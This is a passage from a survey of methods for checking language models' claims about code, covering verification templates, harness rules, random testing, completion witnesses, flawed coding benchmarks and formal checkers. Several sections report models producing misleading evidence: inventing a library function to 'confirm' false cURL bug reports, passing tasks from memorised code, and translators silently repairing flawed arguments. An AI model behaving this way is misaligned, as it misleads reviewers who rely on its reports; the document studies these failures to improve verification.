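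Ugare and Chandra first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult. The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and took about 2.8 times as many steps. Their percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. Correct verdicts rose from 78 to 93 on the equivalent pairs, but only from 55 to 58 on the others. The template thus mainly prevented false alarms and was much less effective at exposing hidden differences like the one in the Django case. In 12 of the 19 remaining errors, the agent wrongly called a pair equivalent.

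A second experiment used 200 patches written by another agent, half of them correct. The verifying agent compared each patch with a known correct one and could read the tests. The template raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 87.0% to 93.0%, and the smaller Sonnet 4.5's from 84.5% to 91.5%. Agents using the template took about twice as many steps, so the extra reading may explain part of these gains. But reading alone had helped Opus little: without the template, it scored 87.0% as an agent and 86.0% in a single call with no access to the repository.

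On two other tasks, the benefit depended on the model. When Opus had to find the lines responsible for a failing test, its top five guesses covered every faulty place for 47.8% of bugs, up from 43.3%. On 15 questions about real code, its score rose from 78.3% to 87.0%. Sonnet's results hardly changed on either task.

### Whether the template is a certificate

Ugare and Chandra write that their template acts as a certificate because the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but no program checks its entries, so it is not a certificate in the strict sense. In the Django case, an agent could write that the test will pass with the first patch because `format(476, "04d")` returns "0476". The agent would have filled in every field, and the conclusion would follow from the entries, but the verdict would be wrong.

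In the second experiment, agents still made errors that the template was supposed to prevent. Some assumed how a function behaved instead of tracing it as instructed. Others guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from function names, or noticed a real difference between the patches and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

The required form can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One question was whether a program needs a check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a real case in which the directory could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. It missed code further along that already handles this case.

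Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that their format lacks automatic checking. They scored only the final answers, because judging each step would require experts, and they accept that an agent may sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The 93.0% therefore measures only the accuracy of the verdicts, and the share supported by sound arguments is unknown. The template does give a human reviewer specific statements to check, which is easier than reading everything the agent did.

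### Rules for when evidence is enough for a verdict

He and colleagues transfer part of the control from the prompt to a harness, the ordinary program that runs the model and its tools. The model proposes entries for a form, and the harness decides whether to accept each one. It never deletes an accepted entry. When the model proposes a verdict, the harness applies fixed rules to the form and either records the verdict or refuses it and gives the reason. The harness also grades the evidence in each field:

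| Grade | What the harness has established |
|---|---|
| Open | The field has no evidence yet |
| Filled | The model has written something |
| Cited | The text refers to a file and line that exist |
| Witnessed | The harness ran code and observed the event itself |

One of their tasks is to predict, without running anything, whether a patch will pass its tests. For each test it examines, the model must cite code and enter "pass" or "fail". A single "fail" rules out accepting the patch. To accept the patch, the model must also confirm that each examined test exists, work out its least certain result again, and account for the tests it didn't trace. These rules prevent one kind of contradiction that Jin and Chen found, where the model answers "yes" after reporting a failure, as long as it enters the failure in the right field.

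An entry can meet the rules and still be false. As He and colleagues state, a "cited" grade establishes only that the reference exists, not that the claim follows from the code. In the Django case, the model could cite the line in `y` that calls `format` and add the false statement that the call returns "0476". The field would still be graded "cited" because the citation is valid. Anyone can rerun the rules on the finished form without the model and get the same decision, but this confirms only that the form meets the rules.

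The researchers compared their system with a plain agent and with the template from Ugare and Chandra. They used two sets of recent patches, SWE-bench-Live and the harder DeepSWE. Half the patches in each set were good, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell gives accuracy on SWE-bench-Live, then on DeepSWE.

| Model | Plain agent | Template | Harness rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.5% / 65.5% | 68.8% / 69.0% | 70.8% / 71.0% |
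| GLM-5 | 54.7% / 48.5% | 53.1% / 49.5% | 63.0% / 50.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.7% / 47.5% | 51.6% / 48.0% | 60.9% / 49.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 6.2% / 2.5% | 4.7% / 3.5% | 42.7% / 31.7% |

On these patches, the template brought little or no gain over a plain agent, except perhaps for Opus on DeepSWE. The comparison is not an exact repeat of the original experiment, because the agents had no correct patch to compare with. This may explain why even Opus scored far below 93%. The plain agent and the template had only one run each, so small differences may be noise.

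The harness rules helped GLM-5 and MiniMax on SWE-bench-Live, where the agents without the rules had accepted nearly everything. With the rules, GLM-5 caught almost three times as many bad patches but also rejected a few more good ones. Rules that make acceptance harder will produce more rejections whether or not the model gets better at telling good patches from bad, as asking for a fix did on HumanEval. But GLM-5's extra rejections were mostly of bad patches, since its accuracy rose by eight points. On DeepSWE, both models stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen gained a lot for a different reason. Without the rules, it usually failed to reach a verdict, which counted as an error.

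In a separate test, the agent scored the same when limited to as many turns as the plain agent had used, so the improvement doesn't come from working longer. On a second task, finding the lines responsible for a failing test, GLM-5's first guess covered every faulty place in 40% of cases with the rules and 14% without. Most of that improvement came from the running record of evidence and unfinished fields, and the particular form and rules mattered less.

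Only the "witnessed" grade depends on something other than text. He and colleagues used it for warnings from bug-finding tools, some of which are false alarms. The model must write a small program that triggers the suspected fault, and the harness runs it and checks that the fault occurs at the location given in the warning. With GLM-5, the system confirmed 293 of 475 warnings about missing objects, compared with 253 for an agent that could also run code but had no form to fill in. For files and other resources that a program fails to close, the system confirmed 62 of 117 warnings and the agent confirmed 58. On 142 pairs of faulty and repaired methods, the system confirmed every fault and raised no false alarms, although the model submitted attempted triggers for 138 of the repaired methods. When the system finds no trigger within its budget, it reports that it found none and does not declare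 the code safe.

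## What running the program adds

Running the broken `largest` function on [-5, -3] shows that it is wrong, however plausible the argument that it is correct. A passing run covers only the input tested, and if the program has threads that run in an unpredictable order, the next run on the same input may still fail.

A failing run refutes the claim only if the input meets the precondition and the expected result is right. Both people and models get each of these wrong fairly often when writing tests.

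### How much a clean record is worth

If a fraction p of all inputs triggers a bug and a tester draws n inputs independently at random, each draw misses the bug with probability 1 - p, so all n miss it with probability (1 - p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the probability of missing the bug is about 37%.

Random tests can miss a bug that appears only when every number in a list is negative. If each list has ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as not, an average of one list in 1,024 is entirely negative, so a thousand random lists have a 38% chance of missing the bug. Rarer bugs are easier to miss. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a thousand tests miss a bug affecting one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time.

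The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. Setting (1 - p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because (1 - p)^n is close to e^(-pn) for small p, and e^(-3) is about 0.05. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. A program that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs, and no number of runs lowers it to zero.

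The bound assumes that the tester draws inputs independently, from the same distribution that the program will receive in use, and can recognise every wrong result. How often the bug in `largest` causes a failure depends on that distribution. With lists of two numbers instead of ten, the bug affects a quarter of all inputs, and with lists of twenty it affects about one in a million. On winter temperatures in Antarctica, the function will fail nearly every time.

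Fifty passing tests do not put the failure rate below 3/50 if the tests were hand-picked rather than drawn at random. Hand-picked tests can be much better than random ones, since a tester who thinks of negative numbers finds the bug in `largest` at once, but they can also all miss the same bug. Amrollahi and colleagues recount that the binary search in Java's standard library contained a bug for nearly a decade. It found the midpoint of a range by adding the two end positions and halving the sum, which overflows a 32-bit integer when the array is large enough, and nobody had tested it on an array that large. Tests written by a model have the same weakness, and fifty variations on one idea may reveal little more than a single test would.

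### Checking random inputs against a general rule

Random testing needs some way to judge results that nobody has worked out in advance. Property-based testing does this with a general rule that every correct result must satisfy. For `largest`, postconditions A and B can serve as the rule:

```
import random

for trial in range(1000):
    length = random.randint(1, 10)
    values = [random.randint(-100, 100) for _ in range(length)]
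    result = largest(values)
    assert result in values
    assert all(result >= v for v in values)
```

Each `assert` stops the program if its condition is false. About one list in ten contains only negative numbers, so this test almost always exposes the bug within the first few dozen trials. Varying the length makes the test much more effective, because short lists are often all negative. Property-based testing tools usually then look for a smaller input that still fails, such as [-1], which makes the cause easier to see.

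The rule has to be complete as well as true. Without the line `assert result in values`, only postcondition B remains, and the broken function satisfies B on every list, so the test would pass however long it ran. The random inputs can also hide a bug that appears only in lists of more than ten numbers, since this code never produces one. The 3/n bound does apply here to a run with no failures, but only for lists drawn this way.

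When the question is whether two programs are equivalent, the rule can simply be that they return the same result on every random input.

### Turning a claim into a program that fails

All of this needs a program that runs, but a model often sees only one function from a large code base, and its claim may depend on code it has not seen. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, define what would support a claim in this situation. A completion is the fragment, unchanged, together with whatever code turns it into a whole program. Some completions are absurd, so one also has to decide which are admissible. One might admit only those in which the missing functions behave as their names and documentation suggest. A completion witness for a claimed bug must then meet three conditions:

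1. It is an admissible completion of the fragment.
2. It compiles and runs.
3. It exhibits the bug when it runs.

One example comes from cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers receive many false bug reports written by AI. A report concerned this function:

```
static int storebuffer(unsigned char outc, void *f) {
    char **buffer = f;
    **buffer = (char)outc;
    (*buffer)++;
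    return 0;
}
```

A cURL function writes one character to a buffer and moves the writing position forward without checking that there is room. An easy witness for an overflow allocates a one-byte buffer and calls the function twice, and a memory-error detector confirms that the second call writes outside the buffer. The cURL developers still rejected a report of this overflow, because code that calls the function is supposed to check for room first.

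The witness proves that some program containing the function overflows, and that whoever decided what was admissible would allow that program. It does not prove that cURL overflows, which would require making cURL itself fail or showing that its code calls the function in this way.

Failing to find a witness does not prove that none exists, because the search may have missed it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write completions and revise them for up to three rounds, while outside tools checked whether each one ran and showed the bug. The model found witnesses for 43 of 50 known vulnerabilities in real software, but not for the other seven, which are just as real. A claim that code is safe covers every admissible completion, so one failing completion refutes it, but an unsuccessful search does not confirm it.

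The first condition is the weak point, because no outside tool can check what is admissible and the researchers left that decision to the model. Given 12 false reports about cURL, the model found no witness for eight and built unrealistic witnesses for the other four. It also built unrealistic witnesses for seven of 15 false claims about solutions to programming contest problems. When the researchers told it to accept any completion that compiled, it "confirmed" 10 of the 12 false cURL reports, sometimes by inventing a library function that returns the wrong length for a string.

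All the unrealistic witnesses disappeared once the researchers added the missing assumptions to the prompt, such as the rule that callers check for room. But by then the researchers knew which assumptions to add, and a user who doesn't know whether a report is true may not know that. The user still gets a short program in which the assumptions are visible, and a developer can usually tell quickly whether they hold.

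### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Most benchmarks for coding models count a solution as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests. When researchers add tests, many of these solutions turn out to be wrong. In an early example, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which extended HumanEval with model-written inputs and mutated versions of existing inputs. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), the new set was 81 times as large and lowered pass rates by 13.6% to 15.3% on average.

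SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from Python projects. To check a patch, the benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed along with their own fix. Developers write such tests to check that fix, so the tests can miss errors in other patches. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on patches from three coding tools that had passed the benchmark. Of these patches, 7.8% failed.

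A model then wrote tests designed to pass with either the tool's patch or the developers' fix and fail with the other. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. One of those patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When a certain setting was off, SymPy's faulty check for imaginary numbers rejected ordinary points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The developers repaired the check, while the tool's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. The tool's version then accepted ordinary points, as the benchmark's test required, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

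A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, and they note that many issue descriptions are vague. More tests would not settle these cases until someone decides what the program should do. The researchers estimate that, overall, the weaknesses inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

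Later estimates vary with how hard the researchers looked. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that added tests showed 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) on SWE-bench Verified to be wrong. That percentage probably covers only patches for tasks where the added tests found a gap, because the same tests lower leading agents' scores by only about one point, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-ABS* used a model to write faulty variants of the correct patch that still passed, and then to write tests that catch them. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

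Some of these rejections may be unfair. In one Django task, agents had to change how the framework passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but the original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed that test but failed a new one whose password was not text. The task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords. They tried to remove tests that depend on details of the developers' fixes, but models did much of that filtering too.

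### Correct programs that fail their tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits tests that make the opposite error. It covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the tasks that models usually solve is unknown.

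In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. The task about SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function describes one bug, but the developers' change fixed three, and the tests cover them all.

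A model can also pass such tests from memory. OpenAI describes a task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its chain of thought included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A pass on this task is evidence that the model had seen Django's later code or release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, from a second audit, that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests accept incomplete fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a test whose expected answer is wrong. The operator `isnotoneof` should return true when a value is not in a list, but the project first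 implemented it incorrectly, and the benchmark copied the tests from that time. The test expects false for the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], even though 3 is not in the list, so a correct solution fails. Wang, Huang and colleagues took the tasks for their study of agents' false claims from this benchmark, so they may have mislabelled some runs as failures or successes.

### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the patch

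One response is to bring back human judgment. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

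The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, but others because of poor style, so the result does not mean that half the patches were wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Newer benchmarks include such judgments in the grading. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it. A model adapts some of the tests to the names and wording a solution uses, so that good solutions aren't rejected for superficial reasons. Task writers also check whether deliberately wrong solutions can pass and whether unusual but valid ones can fail.

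Even a proof that a patch is correct doesn't settle whether it should be merged. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through it and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so no test of its output could tell the two versions apart, but the patch fails a mandatory criterion. The maintainer is concerned that if someone later changes where the function sends its output, the lines of a single warning would end up in different places.

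### Tests from the model that wrote the code

Coding agents routinely write their own tests and use them to decide whether they have finished. These tests catch slips well. If a model tests its `largest` function on [-5, -3] with -3 as the expected answer, it will find the bug. The tests are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash guessed that the forum software compared tags exactly, it had no reason to test whether an ordinary user could create `locked` by typing LOCKED. Likewise, if the author of a missile program calculates the expected answers from the wrong circle, every test will pass. If a model copies the expected results from its program's output, the tests can't find any error already in the program.

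FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code and requires them to fail. This eliminates tests that would pass whatever the code did. But a test can fail on the old code and still check for the wrong behavior in the new code.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of that gap. Coding agents wrote tests for 619 real tasks, and the researchers ran those tests on 82,579 patches that the projects' official tests had already sorted into correct and wrong. The last column of the table counts the tasks on which the agent's tests failed on the unfixed code, passed with the reference fix, and correctly classified every other patch.

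| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 62% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 67% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80% | 41% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6-Sol's tests failed on the unfixed code and passed with the reference fix in 59% of tasks, so that check alone misses most of the problems. The last column is a strict standard, because each task has an average of 133 patches and one mistake fails the task. The researchers had also removed the tasks on which agents' tests reliably reproduced the bug. The acceptance rates are more worrying in practice, because an agent that trusts a test like these may keep changing a patch that is already correct. The high rejection rates also look less impressive when half the correct patches fail too.

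Some of these errors come from different interpretations of the task. Caddy, a web server, needed a fix so that a setting could list several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6-Sol's test ignored it. Its test also required an error message when the list was empty, which the official tests do not check. The task description mentions neither point. Lu, Wang and colleagues took the patches from many different agents, so the figures do not measure how well a model's tests judge its own code. If a model misreads the task in the same way when writing the patch and the tests, its tests will accept its own patch more readily than these figures suggest, even when the patch is wrong.

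## Translating an explanation into logic and checking it

A test result depends only on the program, so a passing test doesn't show whether the model's explanation is right. To check the explanation, a model can translate its steps into logic, and a program can then check whether the conclusion follows. Sistla and colleagues built such a checker to catch the kinds of false steps they had found by hand. Formal tools can instead analyze the code directly, but they often need an elaborate build set-up and tend to be overly conservative. A language model works on the source code as it stands and quickly narrows a large code base to the relevant parts.

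An explanation establishes its answer if two implications hold:

- The code implies the claims, which means that everything the model states about the program is true.
- The claims imply the property, which means that the answer follows if the claims are true.

Sistla and colleagues check only whether the claims imply the property. They leave comparing the claims with the code to future work, and suggest a static analysis tool could supply the facts about the code. They also assume the user has already written down the property to be shown.

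### Claims as facts, the property as rules

The checker uses Datalog, a language in which a program consists of facts and of rules for deriving more facts. The paper introduces it with a toy program, shown here with other names and numbers, that should pass only 0 to the function `output`:

```
1. int p = 0;
2. int q = 7;
3. output(q);
4. int r = p;
5. output(r);
```

The model's claims about this program become five facts, each with a line number:

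```
defZero("p", 1).
defNonZero("q", 2).
outputFn("q", 3).
copy("r", "p", 4).
outputFn("r", 5).
```

The rules, slightly condensed here, state what follows from such facts. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and".

```
defZero(x, l)    :- copy(x, y, l), defZero(y, k), k < l.
defNonZero(x, l) :- copy(x, y, l), defNonZero(y, k), k < l.
isUnsafe()       :- outputFn(x, l), defNonZero(x, k), k < l.
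```

A Datalog engine applies the rules until it can derive nothing new. Here it derives that `r` is 0, because line 4 copies `p`. It also derives `isUnsafe()`, because line 3 outputs `q`, which line 2 set to a value other than 0. The claims therefore imply that the program is unsafe, which is right.

Suppose the model mistranslates line 2 as `defZero("q", 2)`. The engine can no longer derive `isUnsafe()`, so the program counts as safe. The deduction is valid, but it starts from a false claim, and the method never checks that claim against line 2. Leaving out the fact about line 2 would have the same effect, because Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false.

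### What the checker confirmed and what it got wrong

The first experiment used the 100 explanations that Gemini had written for 20 memory bugs, 88 of which people had judged valid. To confirm an explanation, the engine had to derive that some expression has no value at one point, that it flows to another point, and that the program uses it there. The checker confirmed fewer than half of the valid explanations:

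| Model that wrote the facts | Attempts at writing them | Valid explanations confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | One | 18 of 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Five, combined | 36 of 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 27 of 88 |

The main problem was that Gemini 2.0 Flash often left out facts that the explanation contained. Combining five attempts filled many of the gaps. The 36 confirmed explanations covered 13 of the 20 bugs, and the checker confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations.

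Sistla and colleagues consider it safe to combine attempts because the formal checks would catch any inconsistency. This seems too optimistic, because the property only requires that certain facts exist. Adding a fact can therefore never invalidate a proof, and an invented fact could complete one.

The second experiment used the 20 equivalence questions on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had given eight wrong verdicts. The facts describe both programs, and the rules require every variable of interest at the end of one program to have an equivalent in the other. The checker has no information about what functions do, so it treats two calls as equal only if they have the same function name and equivalent arguments. This was enough to reject the false claim that `has_value` and `IsEmpty` are opposites.

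The checker caught six of the eight wrong verdicts and missed two. It also confirmed nine of the twelve right verdicts and contradicted the other three. These totals hide a strong lean in one direction:

| Pairs | Checker: equivalent | Checker: not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 equivalent pairs | 3 | 5 |
| 12 different pairs | 0 | 12 |

A checker that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors and missed the same two. The evidence that this checker does better is that it accepted three equivalent pairs and no non-equivalent ones. Its agreement with the model is therefore informative when the verdict is "equivalent", although they agreed on that verdict in only three cases. Agreement is much less informative when the verdict is "not equivalent", because the checker agreed with all eight of the model's "not equivalent" verdicts and two were wrong.

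The method failed to recognise five equivalent pairs. In one, the only difference was that a `switch` statement had become a chain of `if` and `else`, and the available facts could not express that the two make the same choice. All five errors came from the five questions that the researchers knew the method could not fully handle. They had picked the other 15 because the method could handle them, so the error rate on ordinary questions might be quite different.

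### When the translator improves the argument

A model writes the facts, so this kind of checking partly brings back the problem it was meant to solve. The translator can misread code or leave out a case, just as the author of the explanation can. It can also repair a bad argument. In the memory experiment, the translator's prompt included a warning that the explanation might gloss over details and an instruction to fill in missing links from the code. The check may therefore confirm a more complete argument than the one the user reads.

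In the equivalence experiment, the connection to the explanation is even looser. The model writes the facts from the code excerpts, and the check ignores the prose justification. In effect, the check compares two readings of the code by the same model, one in prose and one in facts.

*LeanSide* (2026) offers some evidence on how often translators correct mistakes, though in mathematics rather than code. Its system translates students' proof steps into the language of the proof assistant Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the system usually corrected it silently, although the prompt said to preserve the student's meaning. A checker given the corrected step would miss the student's error.

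A translator that knows how the argument for `largest` usually goes might write that `best` starts as `values[0]`, even when the function being explained is the broken one. The proof would then succeed, but it would be a proof about the repaired function. Running the solver would not expose the substitution. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that two translations can lead to the same verdict even if only one of them matches the original text.

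### Using the translation only for feedback

A mistranslation does less harm if nobody relies on the translation for the final result. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, built a tool called LORIS on this principle. It looks for loop invariants in C programs in four steps:

1. A model proposes invariants, and the verifier Frama-C tests the three conditions on a loop invariant.
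2. If a condition fails, the model writes a step-by-step proof in prose that it holds.
3. A separate session of the same model translates each step into implications of the form "if this, then that".
4. The solver Z3 tests the implications. LORIS tells the model which ones are invalid, and the model proposes new invariants.

In the paper's main example, rewritten here with a `while` loop, `m` is a positive whole number and `unknown()` returns an arbitrary value:

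```
int a = 0;
int j = 1;
while (j <= m) {
    if (unknown()) a = a + 1;
    else a = a - 1;
    j = j + 1;
}
assert(-m <= a && a <= m);
```

Each of the `m` passes moves `a` up or down by 1, so the assertion is true. GPT-4o proposed three invariants: `a` lies between `-(j - 1)` and `j - 1`, `j` is at least 1, and `m` is greater than 0. All three hold at entry and every pass preserves them, but they don't imply the assertion at exit, because the failed loop test adds only that `j` is greater than `m`. The program never reaches m = 1, j = 5 and a = 4, but those values satisfy the invariants and the exit condition even though `a` is greater than `m`.

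When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were too weak, it replaced the first one with the assertion. The assertion is true throughout the run, but its being true before an iteration does not guarantee that it is true afterward. If `a` equals `m` and the loop runs again, `a` can become `m + 1`.

LORIS gave more specific feedback. In its prose proof, the model had substituted `m + 1` for `j` at the end of the loop. The translation of this step was `(j > m) ==> (j == m + 1)`, which Z3 found invalid. Told about this step, the model added the invariant `j <= m + 1`, which meets all three conditions:

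- At entry, `j` is 1 and `m` is positive, so `j` is at most `m + 1`.
- A pass begins only if `j` is at most `m`, so after the increase `j` is at most `m + 1`.
- At exit, `j` is greater than `m` and at most `m + 1`, so it equals `m + 1`. The bound on `a` then becomes the assertion.

The model's statement that the loop ends with `j` equal to `m + 1` was true, but it did not follow from anything established so far. Comparing the statement with the program would not have revealed this error in the inference.

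Li, Yan and colleagues call the prose proof the model's thinking process. But the model writes the proof after its guess has failed, so the proof may not reflect how the model arrived at the guess. This matters little, because a gap in the proof can still point to a missing invariant.

They had three reasons not to ask for a full proof script in a proof assistant such as Coq or Isabelle. First, a script looks very different from a prose proof, so the translation is more likely to be unfaithful. Second, scripts written by models often fail for technical reasons, such as applying a theorem wrongly. Third, it is hard to trace a failure in the script back to the flawed step in the prose. For example, if a script tries to use "m = n" where Coq expects "n = m", the error message gives no information about the reasoning.

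Li, Yan and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs with a single loop. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 of them at least once and succeeded in 93.1% of all runs. Two earlier tools, which give the model counterexamples instead of comments on its reasoning, succeeded in about 85% of runs with the same model. Of LORIS's 2,141 successful runs, 882 needed at least one round of feedback. The researchers don't report results for a version that only asked the model to try again, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the feedback rather than the extra attempts.

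In ten sampled runs, the researchers judged 90 of 108 translated steps correct. One recurring mistake was to turn the assignment `x = x + 1` into an equation, which no number satisfies. Such an error can waste a round by reporting a false flaw to the model or hiding a real one. It can't make Frama-C accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C checks the invariants directly, without using the translation.

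Checking separate steps also can't correct a misunderstanding of the whole program. One program that LORIS failed to solve has a branch that would make `y` negative, but the branch can never run. It requires `y > 10 * w` and `z >= 100 * x`, while in every pass `z` equals `10 * w` and `y` is at most `100 * x`, so `y` would have to be greater than itself. GPT-4.1 assumed that `y` could be negative, and after feedback it kept repairing the invariants for negative values instead of rechecking the assumption.

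### Guessing an invariant and letting a verifier decide

LORIS is an elaborate form of a simpler pattern, in which a model guesses and a sound verifier checks the guess. The model doesn't need to explain its guess. A wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof, and a good guess is just as useful even if the model reached it by bad reasoning.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, reduce the pattern to two questions for the verifier: whether the proposed invariant is true every time the program reaches the loop, and whether the target property holds assuming the invariant. In their example, the target is that `x` never equals 700 at the end. The invariant `x > 0` is true but doesn't help prove this. The invariant that `x` leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 is enough, because 700 is a multiple of 7. A yes to both questions proves the property, but a yes to the second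 alone doesn't, because that answer assumes the invariant is true.

The verifier confirmed GPT-5.2's invariants for 710 of 866 competition programs, compared with 342 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. But a confirmed invariant may do little to help the verifier solve a program. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, GPT-5.2's guesses allowed the verifier to solve 21 programs that it couldn't solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, there was only one such program. On a harder collection, where the verifier alone had solved nothing in ten minutes, it solved 24 programs with the guesses.

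Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Only seven of the invariants were wrong. In 19 cases, the model had just repeated the target property, which leaves the verifier with the same problem, and another nine invariants were trivial bounds. When a model proposes an invariant under this arrangement, the more common problem is that the invariant is true but doesn't help, unlike in prose explanations, where the concern is plausible-sounding errors.

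Even small models can become much better at guessing invariants with training. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) systematically damaged correct Dafny invariants, for example by changing `<=` to `<`. They then trained models on the damaged versions, Dafny's error messages and the correct originals. After training, the small model Gemma-4-E4B found sufficient invariants at the first attempt for 50.8% of 472 test programs, up from 8.1%. Allowing up to five attempts with error messages raised this only to 53.6%.

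Larger models do better on similar tasks. In DafnyBench, the benchmark those programs come from, models must restore missing invariants and other proof hints. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single newer model.

Some of the success in such systems comes from steps that don't use the language model. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, solved 431 of 499 problems with an open model that ran on a local machine. Their system first tries simple comparisons between the program's variables and constants, and this step solved 75 problems without calling a model. They warn that a false invariant can mislead a developer who reads it without running the verifier.

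The pattern applies to fewer questions than free explanation, because someone must be able to state the question formally and a verifier must be able to handle the code. He and his colleagues mention questions that often don't meet these requirements, such as whether an outside parser is safe.

### When the model also writes the specification

In the work described so far, a person supplied the property and the model helped to prove it. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) gave models the harder task of writing the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants themselves. Their benchmark, FormalBench, contains 700 short Java programs, and a verifier called OpenJML tests whether each program meets the specification the model wrote for it.

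The best models of early 2025 succeeded on about 10% of the programs. Examples and detailed instructions raised the top score to 16.6%, but success on programs with loops stayed below 10%. The most common failures were syntax errors, followed by the use of operators, such as a sum over all elements of a list, that the verifier couldn't reason about without extra lemmas. Unprovable postconditions, unprovable invariants and numbers that might exceed the permitted range together made up nearly 30% of failures. These three kinds of failure can occur because the statement is false, the precondition is too weak, or the model omitted a fact that the verifier needs.

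When given error messages and advice tailored to each type of failure, the models repaired 79% of the invariant failures in the first round. But the overall success rate rose only from about 16% to 20%, while the failure rate fell from over 50% to under 30%. Most of the specifications that stopped failing must therefore have become "unknown", meaning the verifier could neither prove nor refute them.

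Le-Cong and colleagues also rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour. When a model had written a verifiable specification for the original, it failed on 27% to 39% of the rewritten versions, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the models depend on syntax. But each model's overall success rate fell by less than two percentage points, so the models must also have succeeded on some rewritten programs after failing on the original versions. As with the LiveCodeBench rewrites, randomness in the answers probably explains some of the instability.

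These scores are out of date, and they also depend on the set-up. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) includes a test of SpecGen, which lets a model revise its specification after errors. On a different set of Java programs, 78% of SpecGen's attempts passed OpenJML with a Claude model and 51% passed with the old GPT-3.5. The same GPT-3.5 had reached at most 12.6% on FormalBench, so the different programs and the chance to revise must explain much of that gap.

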